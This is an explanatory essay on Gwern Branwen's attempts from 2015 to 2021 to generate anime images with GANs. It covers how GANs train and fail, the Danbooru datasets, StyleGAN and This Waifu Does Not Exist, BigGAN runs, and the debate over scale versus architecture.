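# Gwern Branwen's anime-image GAN experiments and the argument for scale in AI

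## How GANs work, and why they failed on anime from 2015 to 2018

Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of an independent writer and researcher who publishes long essays on artificial intelligence, psychology, statistics and other subjects at gwern.net. Gwern says the best known are about AI scaling, anime neural networks, darknet markets and self-experiments. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced Gwern as one of the first people to foresee the scaling of large language models. Gwern's work on AI scaling and on anime is connected. From 2015 to 2021, Gwern tried to get neural networks to draw anime, the style of Japanese animation and comics, at first alone and later with volunteers. Most attempts used a type of model called a generative adversarial network (GAN), and almost nothing worked for the first three years.

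### Two networks in competition

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator takes a list of random numbers, the latent vector, and turns it into an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs a single number, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the training data and not from the generator. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police: each side's progress forces the other to improve. Formally, the two networks play a game over one quantity, V:

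$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here x is a real image drawn from the training distribution p_data, and z is a latent vector drawn from a fixed noise distribution p_z. G(z) is the image the generator makes from z, D(·) is the discriminator's probability that an image is real, and 𝔼 is the average over many draws. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a probability near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated images a probability near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise V and the generator's weights to lower it.

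Training alternates between two updates. The first adjusts the discriminator's weights using a minibatch (the set of images for a single update) of real images and another of generated ones. The second adjusts the generator, which never receives a training image. This step generates images from fresh latent vectors and uses the discriminator to find which pixel changes would make them pass as real.

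In theory, training can end with the generator reproducing the data perfectly. Let p_g be the distribution of the generator's images. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)). With that discriminator, V reaches its minimum of −log 4 when p_g equals p_data, and the discriminator outputs ½ for every image. But the convergence proof assumes unlimited capacity, a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, and direct updates to p_g, whereas real training adjusts the weights of finite networks. Three years later, Goodfellow (2017) acknowledged in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that nobody had a theoretical argument for or against such games converging.

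A training step that lowers one network's loss can raise the other's. In a toy version of this game, one player picks x to make the product xy small, the other picks y to make it large, and the equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both take a gradient step of size ε at the same time, x becomes x − εy and y becomes y + εx. The squared distance from the equilibrium then grows by a factor of 1 + ε², so the players spiral away from it. In a GAN, the corresponding failure is divergence, in which training breaks down until the output is useless.

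Mode collapse is the other classic failure. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by turning every latent vector into the one image the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, the generator moves to another, and this cycle can repeat without the generator ever covering the variety in the data. According to Goodfellow's tutorial, total collapse is rare, but partial collapse, such as generating many views of the same dog, is common.

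Karras, Aila and colleagues at Nvidia found in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) that collapse usually takes only about a dozen minibatches. It tends to start when the discriminator overshoots and sends the generator exaggerated gradients, after which the signals in both networks escalate. High resolution makes training harder because larger generated images are easier to tell from real ones. When they are too easy to tell apart, the gradients can point in more or less random directions and give the generator little useful guidance. Large images also take up so much memory that the minibatches have to shrink, which makes training even less stable.

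### Why anime

Gwern's tutorial *Making Anime Faces With StyleGAN* gives two reasons for trying anime. Making computers draw it was funny, and more fun than generating another set of celebrity headshots. Gwern also wanted to know whether drawings would come out better, worse, faster or with different faults, which few researchers had tested because they trained almost exclusively on photographs.

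There were reasons to expect a difference. *Danbooru2021* (Branwen and the Danbooru community, 2022) points out that many illustrations are black-and-white line art, and that even the coloured ones depend much more on lines than on texture. Artists leave surfaces flat or fill them with a stock pattern. In a photograph of a leopard, a classifier can use the yellow fur and black spots in every patch, whereas a line drawing has only an outline, though people still recognise the animal at once.

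Gwern's first attempts, around 2015, used DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN. To keep the task small, Gwern trained it on about 5,000 to 10,000 faces of a single character. A favourite was Asuka Souryuu Langley from *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, whose red-blonde hair, blue eyes and red hair ornaments made it easy to see whether a run was making progress. Over many runs on a laptop and a borrowed desktop, DCGAN typically produced reddish blobs and then diverged or crashed. GANs were already producing passable faces on CelebA, a standard collection of celebrity photographs.

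Gwern guessed that the datasets were too small and began building a large one. The images came from Danbooru, a website where anime fans upload illustrations and tag them in great detail by franchise, character, artist and contents. The first release, Danbooru2017, came out on 13 February 2018 with 2.94 million images and 77.5 million tags, about 26 per image. Danbooru2018 had 3.33 million images, and by Danbooru2021 the collection had grown to 4.9 million images and more than 162 million tags. To get faces, Gwern ran a detector made for anime, since ordinary face detectors fail on drawings. Perhaps 90% of its crops were excellent, but some of the others showed elbows and armpits instead of faces.

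### The failures

With millions of images to train on, Gwern tried models from what researchers called the GAN zoo, choosing those with strong published results and open code. He used WGAN-GP for most of the early face work, with poor results. It replaces the original GAN objective with one that works better when real and generated images are far apart. Adding two to four extra layers between the latent vector and the rest of the generator helped somewhat. Gwern also tried SAGAN, which adds self-attention layers that let distant parts of an image influence each other, and VGAN, which weakens the discriminator by restricting the information that reaches it. Both could generate fuzzy faces 128 pixels wide, though VGAN repeatedly suffered from instability and mode collapse.

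Two of the models Gwern tried, Glow and IntroVAE, were not plain GANs. Glow is a flow model, built only from reversible steps, so every image corresponds to exactly one latent vector. IntroVAE combines adversarial training with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Neither produced interesting results, but neither was trained for long. Glow's published results had taken more than 40 GPU-weeks (a GPU-week is one graphics processor running for a week), and Gwern gave it several GPU-days. He tried IntroVAE late enough to compare it with StyleGAN, the 2019 model that finally succeeded, but trained it for only about 1.7 GPU-days, against an estimated 28 in the original work. Its random samples did not look like faces at all, but a run about 6% as long as the original can't show whether the method was bad or just needed more training.

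The GANs typically diverged after a day or two, collapsed to a narrow range of faces or a single face, or remained stable but settled at a low, blurry level of quality. The most typical fault was mismatched eyes. Each eye's colour was plausible on its own, but the two differed, as though the generator could not coordinate the two sides of the face. Gwern also kept seeing what *Danbooru2021* calls the "watercolor effect", in which areas that should have been flat colour or a simple gradient had noisy, blotchy transitions instead.

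This evidence is informal. Gwern worked mainly on a home workstation with two Nvidia 1080 Ti cards and, apart from DCGAN, ran most models only once or twice, with different code, resolutions and training times. Gwern also judged samples by eye, because the usual measure, FID, compares the statistics of generated and real images as represented by another network, and no good network of that kind existed for anime. The broad finding, that models which did well on celebrity photographs did badly on anime, held across so many architectures that a single faulty set-up is unlikely to explain it. The ranking of the models against each other is much less reliable.

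One project, MakeGirls.moe, did produce recognisable anime faces. Jin and colleagues released it in 2017, and it ran small GANs inside a web browser to draw faces at 256 pixels. The team simplified the problem by training on about 42,000 faces cropped from professional video-game artwork and giving the network rough tags for each image. Goodfellow had noted in his tutorial that labels of any kind almost always improve a GAN's samples dramatically, so he advised against comparing labelled models with unlabelled ones.

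Gwern did not accept MakeGirls.moe as a solution because its faces were small and dull, and nothing showed that careful data cleaning would work for anime faces in general, let alone whole illustrations. That objection was fair if the goal was a general anime generator. Still, Gwern later conceded that the MakeGirls.moe faces had fewer gross mistakes than StyleGAN's, and the project was also a piece of evidence against Gwern's next worry.

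### Could convolutions draw at all?

Every model Gwern had tried relied on convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image and compute each output from a small neighbourhood of pixels. After repeated failures, Gwern began to suspect that convolutional networks could not produce sharp lines or flat regions, and that GANs had succeeded on photographs only because photographs consist almost entirely of blurry texture. But MakeGirls.moe was also convolutional, which already counted against the strong form of this idea.

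In every GAN that Gwern trained on anime, blurry textures formed first, and clean lines and smooth shading appeared only toward the end. Black-and-white images, which have little texture to start from, were even harder to learn. In Gwern's earliest experiments, the networks learned nothing from monochrome datasets, and training on mixed datasets was extremely unstable. Colour-only runs made some progress, so Gwern removed monochrome images from then on.

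Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues seemed to explain this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They made 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with elephant skin, and asked people and convolutional networks to name the object. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the ImageNet photographs. They then repainted those photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer identified the object. When they trained the same architecture on the repainted images, the share of answers matching the shape rose to 81%.

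Gwern read this as support for the milder version, that convolutional networks can learn shape but ordinary training lets them start with texture, which is easier. On this view, starting with texture works for photographs but not for drawings. Gwern proposed testing the idea by repainting anime images in many palettes and textures while keeping the outlines, then seeing whether the older GANs became stable. Gwern couldn't run the experiment because the available style-transfer tools had been trained on photographs and worked badly on anime. The explanation therefore remained a guess, and it relied on tests of classifiers, which label images rather than generate them.

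Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) have since challenged the classifier result too, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They objected that the conflicting images spread the texture over the whole picture, including the background, and that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them toward shape. They instead removed one cue at a time. When they smoothed away texture but kept the edges, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys the shape of parts, it kept 28%, compared with 76% for people. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept 62%.

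This fits poorly with Gwern's account, because a photograph with its texture smoothed away and its edges intact looks rather like a cartoon, and the network handled such images well. Dependence on small local pieces would explain the mismatched eyes, a failure of coordination across the face, better than it would explain the missing lines. But Burgert and colleagues tested only classifiers too, so it is still unclear why the lines came last. In both studies, training changed what a convolutional network relied on, which makes a fixed inability to draw less likely.

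### ProGAN

ProGAN, introduced in a paper by Karras and colleagues, settled Gwern's doubt because it could draw. Its generator and discriminator start with images of only 4×4 pixels. During training, it fades in new layers to both, doubling the resolution each time, up to 1024×1024. The networks learn the large-scale layout first, when there is little to get wrong, and finer detail later. Training also reaches comparable quality two to six times faster because most of the updates happen at low resolution.

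The paper includes a comparison that helps separate the effect of method from that of computing power, because every run stopped after the discriminator had seen ten million real images. Adding progressive growing to an existing WGAN-GP set-up cut the average mismatch between small patches of real and generated celebrity faces from 9.28 to 4.28 on the paper's scale. Shrinking the minibatch then raised it to 46.23, and a series of further adjustments brought it down to 3.56. A better procedure therefore produced a large gain with the same amount of training. Small minibatches, which home users could hardly avoid at high resolution, made the results much worse without the right corrections.

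Gwern ran ProGAN on anime in the autumn of 2018. After more than six GPU-weeks, or over three weeks on the two cards, it produced sharp anime faces. This result refuted the idea that convolutional networks could not draw, but it did not show why ProGAN had succeeded, because ProGAN used a different training procedure and Gwern had also trained it far longer than most of its predecessors.

ProGAN also memorized training images. Gwern trained one on the faces of a single character, Holo, and then generated images along a path from one latent vector to another. The face should change smoothly along such a path, but the images jumped from one face to another with nothing meaningful in between, a sign that the network had stored particular pictures. A later, unfinished run on faces of many characters had low image quality but good variety and no such jumps.

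Gwern took the memorization as good news. The earlier models had underfitted, failing to capture even their training data, which made it hard to tell what to fix. A model that memorizes has capacity to spare, and the known remedies are more data, a smaller network, or more regularization (limits on what the network can learn). Together with BigGAN, a much larger industrial model that had just covered all of ImageNet, this suggested a sequence that Gwern considered common in deep learning. A problem looks hopeless for years, someone slightly modifies an architecture that scales and gets half-credible results, and more data and computing power then solve it. Gwern described this sequence in hindsight, after StyleGAN had succeeded. In late 2018, it was still uncertain whether the last step would work. ProGAN took too much computing power for Gwern to train it properly on anime faces in general,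 so Gwern needed a GAN fast enough to make a bigger model and dataset practical at home.

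## StyleGAN, This Waifu Does Not Exist and the limits of the method, 2019 to 2021

Nvidia's ProGAN team had already designed the faster GAN that Gwern was looking for. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) kept the discriminator and rebuilt the generator, producing what became known as StyleGAN. Nvidia released the code on 4 February 2019, and Gwern immediately began training it on anime faces.

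### How StyleGAN works

ProGAN and most other GANs feed the latent vector only into the generator's first layer, so everything the vector determines, from the tilt of the head to a curl of hair, has to pass through all the later layers. StyleGAN's generator starts every image from the same small block of learned numbers and uses the latent vector to adjust the image at each layer.

The vector z, a list of 512 random numbers, first goes through a mapping network of eight fully connected layers, which turns it into another 512 numbers called w. A second network then builds the image in 18 convolutional layers, two for each resolution from 4×4 pixels to 1024×1024. Each layer computes a stack of feature maps, grids that record where some learned pattern occurs. After each convolution, StyleGAN uses w to rescale every map:

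$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

Here x_i is one feature map, μ(x_i) and σ(x_i) are its mean and standard deviation, and y_{s,i} and y_{b,i} are the "styles", a scale and an offset that the layer computes from w. The formula first removes the map's existing mean and spread, which cancels the previous style, so each style controls only one convolution.

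Styles at different resolutions therefore control features of different sizes. When Karras and colleagues combined styles from two faces, those for the 4×4 and 8×8 layers carried over pose, face shape and glasses. Styles at the next two resolutions carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and those at the finest resolutions carried over mainly the colours. The team also used this style mixing for 90% of the images during training, so that the network could not rely on neighbouring styles matching. Style mixing later proved poorly suited to more varied pictures.

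The random input z always follows the same fixed distribution, whereas real data has gaps. If a training set has no long-haired men, for instance, no part of z should produce one, so the space has to warp around the missing combination. The mapping network's output, w, doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, so the network can undo the warping.

StyleGAN also adds fresh random noise to each pixel at every layer. An older generator has to derive the placement of each hair or freckle from its single input, which uses up capacity and often produces repeating patterns. In StyleGAN, changing the noise moves individual hairs without changing the identity or pose.

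After training, users can trade variety for quality with a setting called truncation. It pulls w toward its average value, w̄:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

At ψ = 0 every image is the same average face, which in Gwern's model was a schoolgirl with brown hair and brown eyes. At 0.5 the faces were consistent but boring, and at 1.2 they were highly original but often badly distorted. Gwern mostly used 0.7.

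### The face run

Gwern trained on 218,794 faces from Danbooru2017. After cropping them with the anime face detector, Gwern deleted duplicates and images with almost no colour, enlarged small crops with waifu2x (a neural network for upscaling anime) and made every file 512 pixels square. To clean the data further, Gwern scored the real images with a trained discriminator and looked through the lowest-scoring ones, which were often bad crops.

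StyleGAN produced better faces in one to three days than ProGAN had in more than three weeks on the same two graphics cards. According to *Making Anime Faces With StyleGAN*, the faces were good within 48 GPU-hours, or one day on both cards, and about 1,000 more GPU-hours mainly improved shoulders and backgrounds. These figures are approximate, since Gwern's total for the published model was about 38 GPU-days, or a little over 900 GPU-hours. Gwern again judged the results by eye, but the difference was too large to depend on fine judgements.

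The variety of the faces impressed Gwern most. Some looked like computer graphics and others like cartoon sketches, watercolours or charcoal, and some recalled the anime of a particular decade. Gwern also turned each layer's output into a picture and found that some layers produced monochrome outlines while others added colour. Gwern suggested that StyleGAN might owe its success partly to combining these outputs into the final image, but Karras and colleagues' original design made the image from the last layer's output alone.

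The finished model also made small datasets usable through transfer learning, in which training continues from an existing model on new images. Gwern's ProGAN had memorized its pictures of the character Holo. Starting from the general face model, which had already learned from other characters, StyleGAN learned to draw her within about four GPU-hours. It used 3,900 images, which Gwern had expanded to 12,600 with altered copies. Gwern then picked about 100 of the best faces from 2,000 and posted them to a Reddit forum for fans of the series without saying where they came from. The post received 248 net upvotes, and only one commenter suspected a neural network. Because Gwern had selected the faces, this response is better evidence of the quality of the model's best samples than of its typical ones.

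### This Waifu Does Not Exist

Other people were building websites that showed random StyleGAN output. One of them, This Person Does Not Exist, showed photographic faces. Gwern made an anime version, This Waifu Does Not Exist, as a joke. "Waifu" is fan slang, from the English "wife", for a fictional woman whom a fan adores.

Gwern's account of the site, also titled *This Waifu Does Not Exist*, describes a single web page that showed a random face beside a random passage of text and replaced both every 15 seconds. The text came from the small version of the language model GPT-2 that OpenAI had released. Gwern prompted it with a long string of anime terms, and it continued with garbled plot summaries. The faces and texts were unrelated, though some pairs happened to be funny. The page had no back button, so a face that disappeared was effectively lost.

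Generating images on demand would have required renting a graphics server for more than $100 a month. Gwern instead made 100,000 faces and 100,000 texts in advance and stored them as ordinary files, about 6 GB in all. Most of the faces used ψ = 0.7, but Gwern made 10,000 at ψ = 1.0 because visitors enjoyed the strangest ones most.

The site went up in February 2019. Gwern's tutorial gives the date as the 14th, but the account of the site gives the 19th, which is when its traffic figures begin. Overnight, someone posted it to a Chinese technology site, and more than 700,000 people visited over the next few days, using over 3.5 TB of bandwidth. By 20 July it had had 1,161,978 users, who stayed for an average of 1 minute 48 seconds, long enough to see about seven faces. Hosting and uncached traffic cost Gwern $98 that February.

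### A better design at nearly the same size

StyleGAN's success makes it harder to use these experiments as an argument for scale. Its generator had 26.2 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), only 13% more than the older design's 23.1 million. Gwern also used the same two graphics cards and far less computing time, so greater scale can hardly explain the improvement.

Karras and colleagues' tests on photographs complicate this a little. On FFHQ, their new collection of 70,000 faces, the original ProGAN set-up had an FID of 8.04. Changing the loss function, adjusting other settings and training for roughly twice as long lowered it to 5.25, with the generator's basic design unchanged. Adding the mapping network, styles and noise then lowered it to 4.40. About three-quarters of the total gain therefore came from training the old design better and for longer. Gwern had no comparable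 breakdown for anime, where the new generator may have mattered more. None of these changes made the model much larger, though.

Gwern's answer is that a field advances when someone finds a design that scales and others then give it far more data and computing power. On this view, a better architecture makes scale useful rather than competing with it. Anime faces don't fit this sequence well, because ProGAN was the first half-credible success and a second change of design then produced good results with less computing power. The account is also easy to apply in hindsight, since any design that succeeds can be called scalable. Its one testable prediction is that StyleGAN should be able to generate harder images if people give it more data and computing power.

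### Portraits and whole pictures

Many of the face crops cut off the top of the head, so Gwern then made a set of about 300,000 wider "portraits" and continued training the face model on them. Gwern expected this to take a week or two, but it took from 8 March to 30 April 2019. The portraits were better than the faces, but Gwern found the improvement much less impressive than the original jump from earlier GANs.

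StyleGAN did worse on whole illustrations. Gwern says the group's runs on Danbooru2018 never got beyond "suggestive blobs" in this period. A collaborator, nshepperd, did somewhat better by starting from an early face model and training it for three to five weeks on one graphics card, with many interruptions. The images contained recognisable anime figures, but the details were poor and the model did not seem to improve steadily. Gwern suspected that the learning rate was too high for minibatches of only four images, too few to represent such varied data. If so, the run had too little compute to be a fair test of StyleGAN.

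Narrower, more uniform data gave better results, sometimes even with far fewer images. Aaron Gokaslan, another collaborator, trained StyleGAN on video-game art with one full-length character per picture. After a week or two on four graphics cards, the results were promising, and the model even reproduced the copyright notices. Later, a developer called Arfafax trained StyleGAN 2, the next version, on only 50,000 carefully aligned and filtered portraits of "furries" (animal characters with human traits). Gwern thought the results were much better than Gwern's own StyleGAN 2 portraits, which came from a model trained on 300,000 images, and credited mainly the data cleaning and, to a lesser extent, longer training.

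### StyleGAN 2 and the failed attempt to enlarge it

StyleGAN images often contained blobs resembling water droplets. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), Karras, Laine and colleagues traced them to the step that normalizes each feature map separately, which discards information about the maps' relative strengths. A generator can get around this by producing one intense spot that dominates a map's statistics, which lets it control the strength everywhere else. StyleGAN 2 adjusts the convolution's weights using expected statistics instead of measuring the actual map, and this removes the droplets.

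The team also dropped progressive growing and added a new restraint called path length regularization. It penalizes the generator by

$$\mathbb{E}_{w,y}\left(\lVert J_w^{T} y \rVert_2 - a\right)^2$$

where J_w describes how each pixel responds to a small change in each entry of w, y is an image of random noise, and a is a running average. The penalty is low when a step of a given length in w changes the image by about the same amount wherever the step begins. This makes the generator smoother and easier to control.

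One set of runs in the paper separates the effect of size from the effect of design. The scores are FIDs on the FFHQ faces:

| | Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Standard size | 4.40 | 3.31 |
| Larger networks | 3.98 | 2.84 |

The revised design helped more than twice as much as the larger networks did, and combining them gave roughly the sum of the two gains. On photographs of cars, which vary more than aligned faces, enlarging the revised model lowered FID from 3.19 to 2.32, a bigger improvement than on faces. Adding path length regularization barely changed FID for faces but raised it for cars from 2.83 to 3.43.

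In 2020 Gwern, Shawn Presser and other members of Tensorfork, an informal group with access to donated Google processors, tried StyleGAN 2 on whole anime pictures, on ImageNet and on parts of a large collection of Flickr photographs. They had far more computing power than Gwern had at home. One ImageNet run processed about 3,000 images a second and had been going for around 45 hours when Presser made a video of its output. If its speed was constant, it had processed nearly half a billion images by then, compared with about 21 million in Gwern's face run.

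The textures could be surprisingly good, but some bodies had too many heads, and some heads floated apart from bodies. Gokaslan estimated an FID of about 120 on ImageNet, while a good BigGAN could reach about 7 (lower is better). The group also enlarged the model to about 1 GB, roughly three times the size of the StyleGAN 2 portrait model, but quality improved only modestly. They concluded that StyleGAN was fundamentally limited because its design gave up power for stability, and they turned to BigGAN.

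### This Anime Does Not Exist

A developer known as Aydao kept working on StyleGAN 2 and showed that this conclusion was too pessimistic. Aydao's version, StyleGAN2-ext, was more than twice as large, at about 1 GB, mostly because its layers had more feature maps. (Gwern gives the file size but no parameter count.) Aydao also removed path length regularization, style mixing and the normalization of the latent vector, and halved the strength of a penalty on the discriminator.

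The training set had about four million images. About 2.82 million were whole pictures from Danbooru2019, and the rest were crops of portraits, single figures and hands. Training took a month or two, with interruptions, on 32 cores of Google's processors. Image quality was poor for the first two million steps and then rose steadily until about four million. The last checkpoint, which Gwern's *‘StyleGAN anime’ directory* lists under 27 November 2020, came after 5.27 million steps.

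The developer nearcyan put the results online on 19 January 2021 as This Anime Does Not Exist. According to near.blog's *This Anime Does Not Exist*, the site opened with 900,000 images and soon had 1.8 million. On its first day it served more than 100 million requests and over 40 TB of data. Visitors could change the truncation setting, ψ, with a "creativity" slider. Gwern's face models began to deteriorate badly around ψ = 1.2, but this model was at its best near 1.1 and still produced some good images at 2.0.

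Its anime illustrations were weak in fine detail. A character could split into two, and necklaces or sleeves faded into whatever was next to them. Much of the writing in the images looked Japanese at a glance but was illegible. Gwern suspected that a smooth latent space represented either-or features poorly. A related model, for example, drew some ponies with stubby half-horns, although the ponies in the original artwork either had a horn or didn't.

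Gwern thought the key was removing path length regularization and style mixing, which let StyleGAN 2 make good use of a larger model, where before it had underfitted and "churned endlessly". The ImageNet run supports part of this, since Tensorfork had built a model of about the same size with only a modest gain, so size alone was not enough. The car photographs also support his explanation, because path length regularization had already hurt the scores on that more varied data.

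These runs don't show exactly how much each change contributed to the improvement. Tensorfork's enlarged model and Aydao's differed in more than their restraints, and Gwern reports no standard-size model that Aydao trained without the restraints. Aydao also added the extra crops and, partway through, stopped randomly cropping whole pictures, which had often cut off heads. Gwern says both changes helped, so part of the improvement came from the data and how Aydao prepared it.

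Later work offers a rough substitute for the missing run. In *StyleGAN-XL*, Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022) cited Gwern's failures as a reason to suspect that the design was limited, then tested it on ImageNet. They started with StyleGAN3, which leaves path length regularization off by default and does not need style mixing. After 15 GPU-days of training at 128 pixels, it still had an FID of 53.57. Removing the two restraints that Gwern had singled out was evidently not enough on ImageNet, at least in a short run with a standard-size model.

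With the same amount of training, Sauer and colleagues lowered the score to 12.24. The largest improvement, to 22.98, came from a much shorter latent vector and a discriminator that processed images through a network already trained to recognise objects. Their final model had three times as many parameters as StyleGAN3 and reached 2.30 at 256 pixels, where another group's StyleGAN 2 had scored 49.20. They concluded that the main obstacle had been the training strategy, not the architecture. Increasing the model's size helped only after they had changed the training, and the pretrained networks supplied knowledge that Aydao's model had to learn from scratch.

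After Aydao's success, Gwern changed the diagnosis and blamed StyleGAN 2's problems mostly on regularization meant for small, uniform datasets, and much less on its architecture. Tensorfork had enlarged a model, seen little improvement and blamed the architecture, but the training settings were holding the model back. Disappointing results from a larger model can therefore be misleading if its regularization was chosen for a smaller one and no one has checked that it still makes sense. Gwern still expected BigGAN to scale better.

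## BigGAN and training on ever larger image collections, 2018 to 2021

Gwern expected more from BigGAN because it had already worked on ImageNet, where StyleGAN did badly. ImageNet has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and they share no common layout for a generator to rely on. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) describes how enlarging an existing GAN produced convincing ImageNet pictures at up to 512 pixels. It also reports how often the enlarged models broke down.

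### What BigGAN changed

BigGAN started from SAGAN, which had given Gwern only fuzzy anime faces. It kept SAGAN's self-attention layers and class labels. The generator receives a category along with the latent vector, and the discriminator judges whether an image looks like a real member of that category. The label enters the generator through its normalization layers:

$$\text{output} = \gamma(c)\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta(c)$$

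This works much like StyleGAN's styles, with γ as the multiplier and β as the offset. Unlike StyleGAN, BigGAN computes γ and β in each layer from c, which combines the label with a piece of the latent vector. It also computes μ and σ, the mean and standard deviation of the feature map x, over the whole minibatch.

During training, BigGAN keeps a second copy of the generator whose weights are a running average of those from recent iterations, and it uses only this copy to produce its final images. Gwern later found that without this averaging, samples were poor and changed drastically at every iteration, as though the generator were circling a good solution without settling on it.

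Brock and colleagues got their largest gains by raising the minibatch from 256 images to 2,048 and then making each layer 50% wider, which roughly doubled the number of parameters. The table shows their results on ImageNet at 128 pixels. The Inception Score is high when a classifier is confident about what each image shows and the images cover many categories.

| Minibatch | Width | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) | Collapse |
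|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (SAGAN) | 64 | 18.65 | 52.52 | None in 1,000,000 iterations |
| 512 | 64 | 15.30 | 58.77 | None in 1,000,000 iterations |
| 1,024 | 64 | 14.88 | 63.03 | None in 1,000,000 iterations |
| 2,048 | 64 | 12.39 | 76.85 | After 732,000 |
| 2,048 | 96 | 9.54 | 92.98 | After about 295,000 |
| 2,048, with further changes | 96 | 8.51 | 99.31 | After about 165,000 |

Brock and colleagues suggested that a larger minibatch covers more of the variety in the data and so gives both networks better gradients. The models also reached their best quality in fewer iterations. With the dataset fixed, larger minibatches and networks produced better images, but the last column shows that they also made training collapse sooner.

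A deeper version, BigGAN-deep, reached an FID of 7.4 and an Inception Score of 166.5 at 128 pixels. Brock and colleagues obtained these scores by setting truncation so that the generated images matched the Inception Score of real ones. Without truncation, the scores were 5.7 and 124.5, still far better than SAGAN's. Training took one to two days on 128 to 512 cores of Google's processors. Gwern estimated the cost at about $20,000, which made a full BigGAN far too expensive to train at home.

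### Stability on ImageNet and on JFT-300M

To find out why the ImageNet runs collapsed, Brock and colleagues tracked how strongly each layer could amplify its input. In some of the generator's layers, this amplification grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse, but limiting it did not prevent the collapse. Penalizing the discriminator for reacting sharply to small changes in an image did prevent it, but reduced the Inception Score by 45% at the penalty's usual strength and by 20% at the weakest setting that still worked. The team got better images by letting each run collapse and using a checkpoint saved beforehand.

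Brock and colleagues then trained BigGAN at 256 pixels on JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million labelled photographs. They kept the 8,500 most common labels, which left 292 million images. These models stayed stable for "many hundreds of thousands of iterations" without the heavy regularization that ImageNet had required. They concluded that larger datasets "may partially alleviate GAN stability issues".

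The larger collection also made better use of larger networks. Doubling the width from 64 to 128 lowered FID on JFT-300M from 23.48 to 13.75, while on ImageNet the team had found no benefit in going that wide. (The JFT scores use a different classifier, so they are not comparable with the ImageNet scores.)

In *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned*, Gwern states the stability result much more strongly than the paper does, writing that BigGAN "gains radically in stability" as the data grows and calling this the paper's most exciting finding. Gwern describes a 300-fold increase in data, though 292 million images is about 228 times the size of ImageNet. Gwern also reports that Brock saw no divergence on JFT-300M, with no tuning or changes to the architecture, which goes only slightly beyond the paper. Gwern asked Brock whether problems with BigGAN explained why so little work had followed it.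 Brock replied that they did not, and that his interests had moved to other kinds of network.

The network trained on JFT-300M lasted longer without collapsing than the ones trained on ImageNet, even though it was wider and wider networks had collapsed sooner on ImageNet. But JFT-300M differs from ImageNet in more than size. It also has over eight times as many labels, and its photographs often contain several objects at different scales. Brock and colleagues did not train on a random ImageNet-sized sample of JFT-300M, which would have separated the effect of the number of images from the effect of their kind.

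### Gwern's own BigGANs

Gwern first tried BigGAN in late 2018, before any official code was available. He trained an unofficial version on faces and whole pictures of the 1,000 most frequently tagged characters, using the characters as class labels. The face run passed a million iterations, but training oscillated enormously, and all the samples changed together. Gwern suspected a faulty architecture or a learning rate that was far too high. The small minibatches also slowed progress. Some of the oscillation may have been normal, since unaveraged BigGAN samples later proved unsteady.

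Brock released a PyTorch version with a trained 128-pixel ImageNet model in March 2019. Gwern's page *Making Anime With BigGAN* describes three experiments with it. The first failed because Gwern thought the discriminator was untrained, when it had come fully trained. Gwern froze the generator and trained the discriminator alone for two days. When Gwern unfroze the generator, the model underwent almost total mode collapse.

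For the next run, Gwern used 212,359 portraits of 1,000 characters from Danbooru2018. The singer Hatsune Miku had 6,624 portraits, while the rarest characters had one or none. Starting from the ImageNet model, BigGAN learned to generate the portraits at 128 pixels in about six GPU-days, or three days on the two home graphics cards. Pretraining on photographs could therefore speed up training on anime. Gwern kept experimenting with the minibatch settings, and the model later diverged and produced only static.

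The third run trained a 256-pixel BigGAN-deep model from scratch. Training on Gwern's own GPUs would have taken more than four months, so he rented a machine with eight newer ones from 2 May to 3 June 2019 for $1,373.64. The run nominally used about 250 GPU-days, but the GPUs were idle about 70% of the time, apparently because they had to keep synchronizing their normalization statistics.

Training went well until somewhere between iterations 80,000 and 90,000, when signs of mode collapse appeared. The last good checkpoint was at iteration 83,520. Aaron Gokaslan, who had trained StyleGAN on video-game art, continued training from a later checkpoint, and the model had almost completely collapsed by iteration 100,000.

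Gwern blamed the small minibatch size. The cards could hold 56 images at once, so the program added up the gradients from eight such groups before each update (gradient accumulation). This gave an effective minibatch of 448 images, less than a quarter of BigGAN's 2,048. Matching BigGAN would have taken 37 groups per update, but bugs crashed the program whenever Gwern went much above 500 images. Since the dataset had 1,000 characters, most of them were missing from any one minibatch. If Brock and colleagues were right that large minibatches help by covering more of the data, training with small ones might well cause a generator to lose some of what it had learned.

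Their own ImageNet results weaken this explanation. Models with minibatches of 256, 512 and 1,024 all lasted a million iterations, and collapse began only when the minibatch size reached 2,048. A small minibatch is more likely to explain mediocre images than a sudden collapse. The portrait collection was only a sixth of the size of ImageNet, so if small datasets cause collapse, as Gwern came to believe, the size of the dataset is at least as likely a cause.

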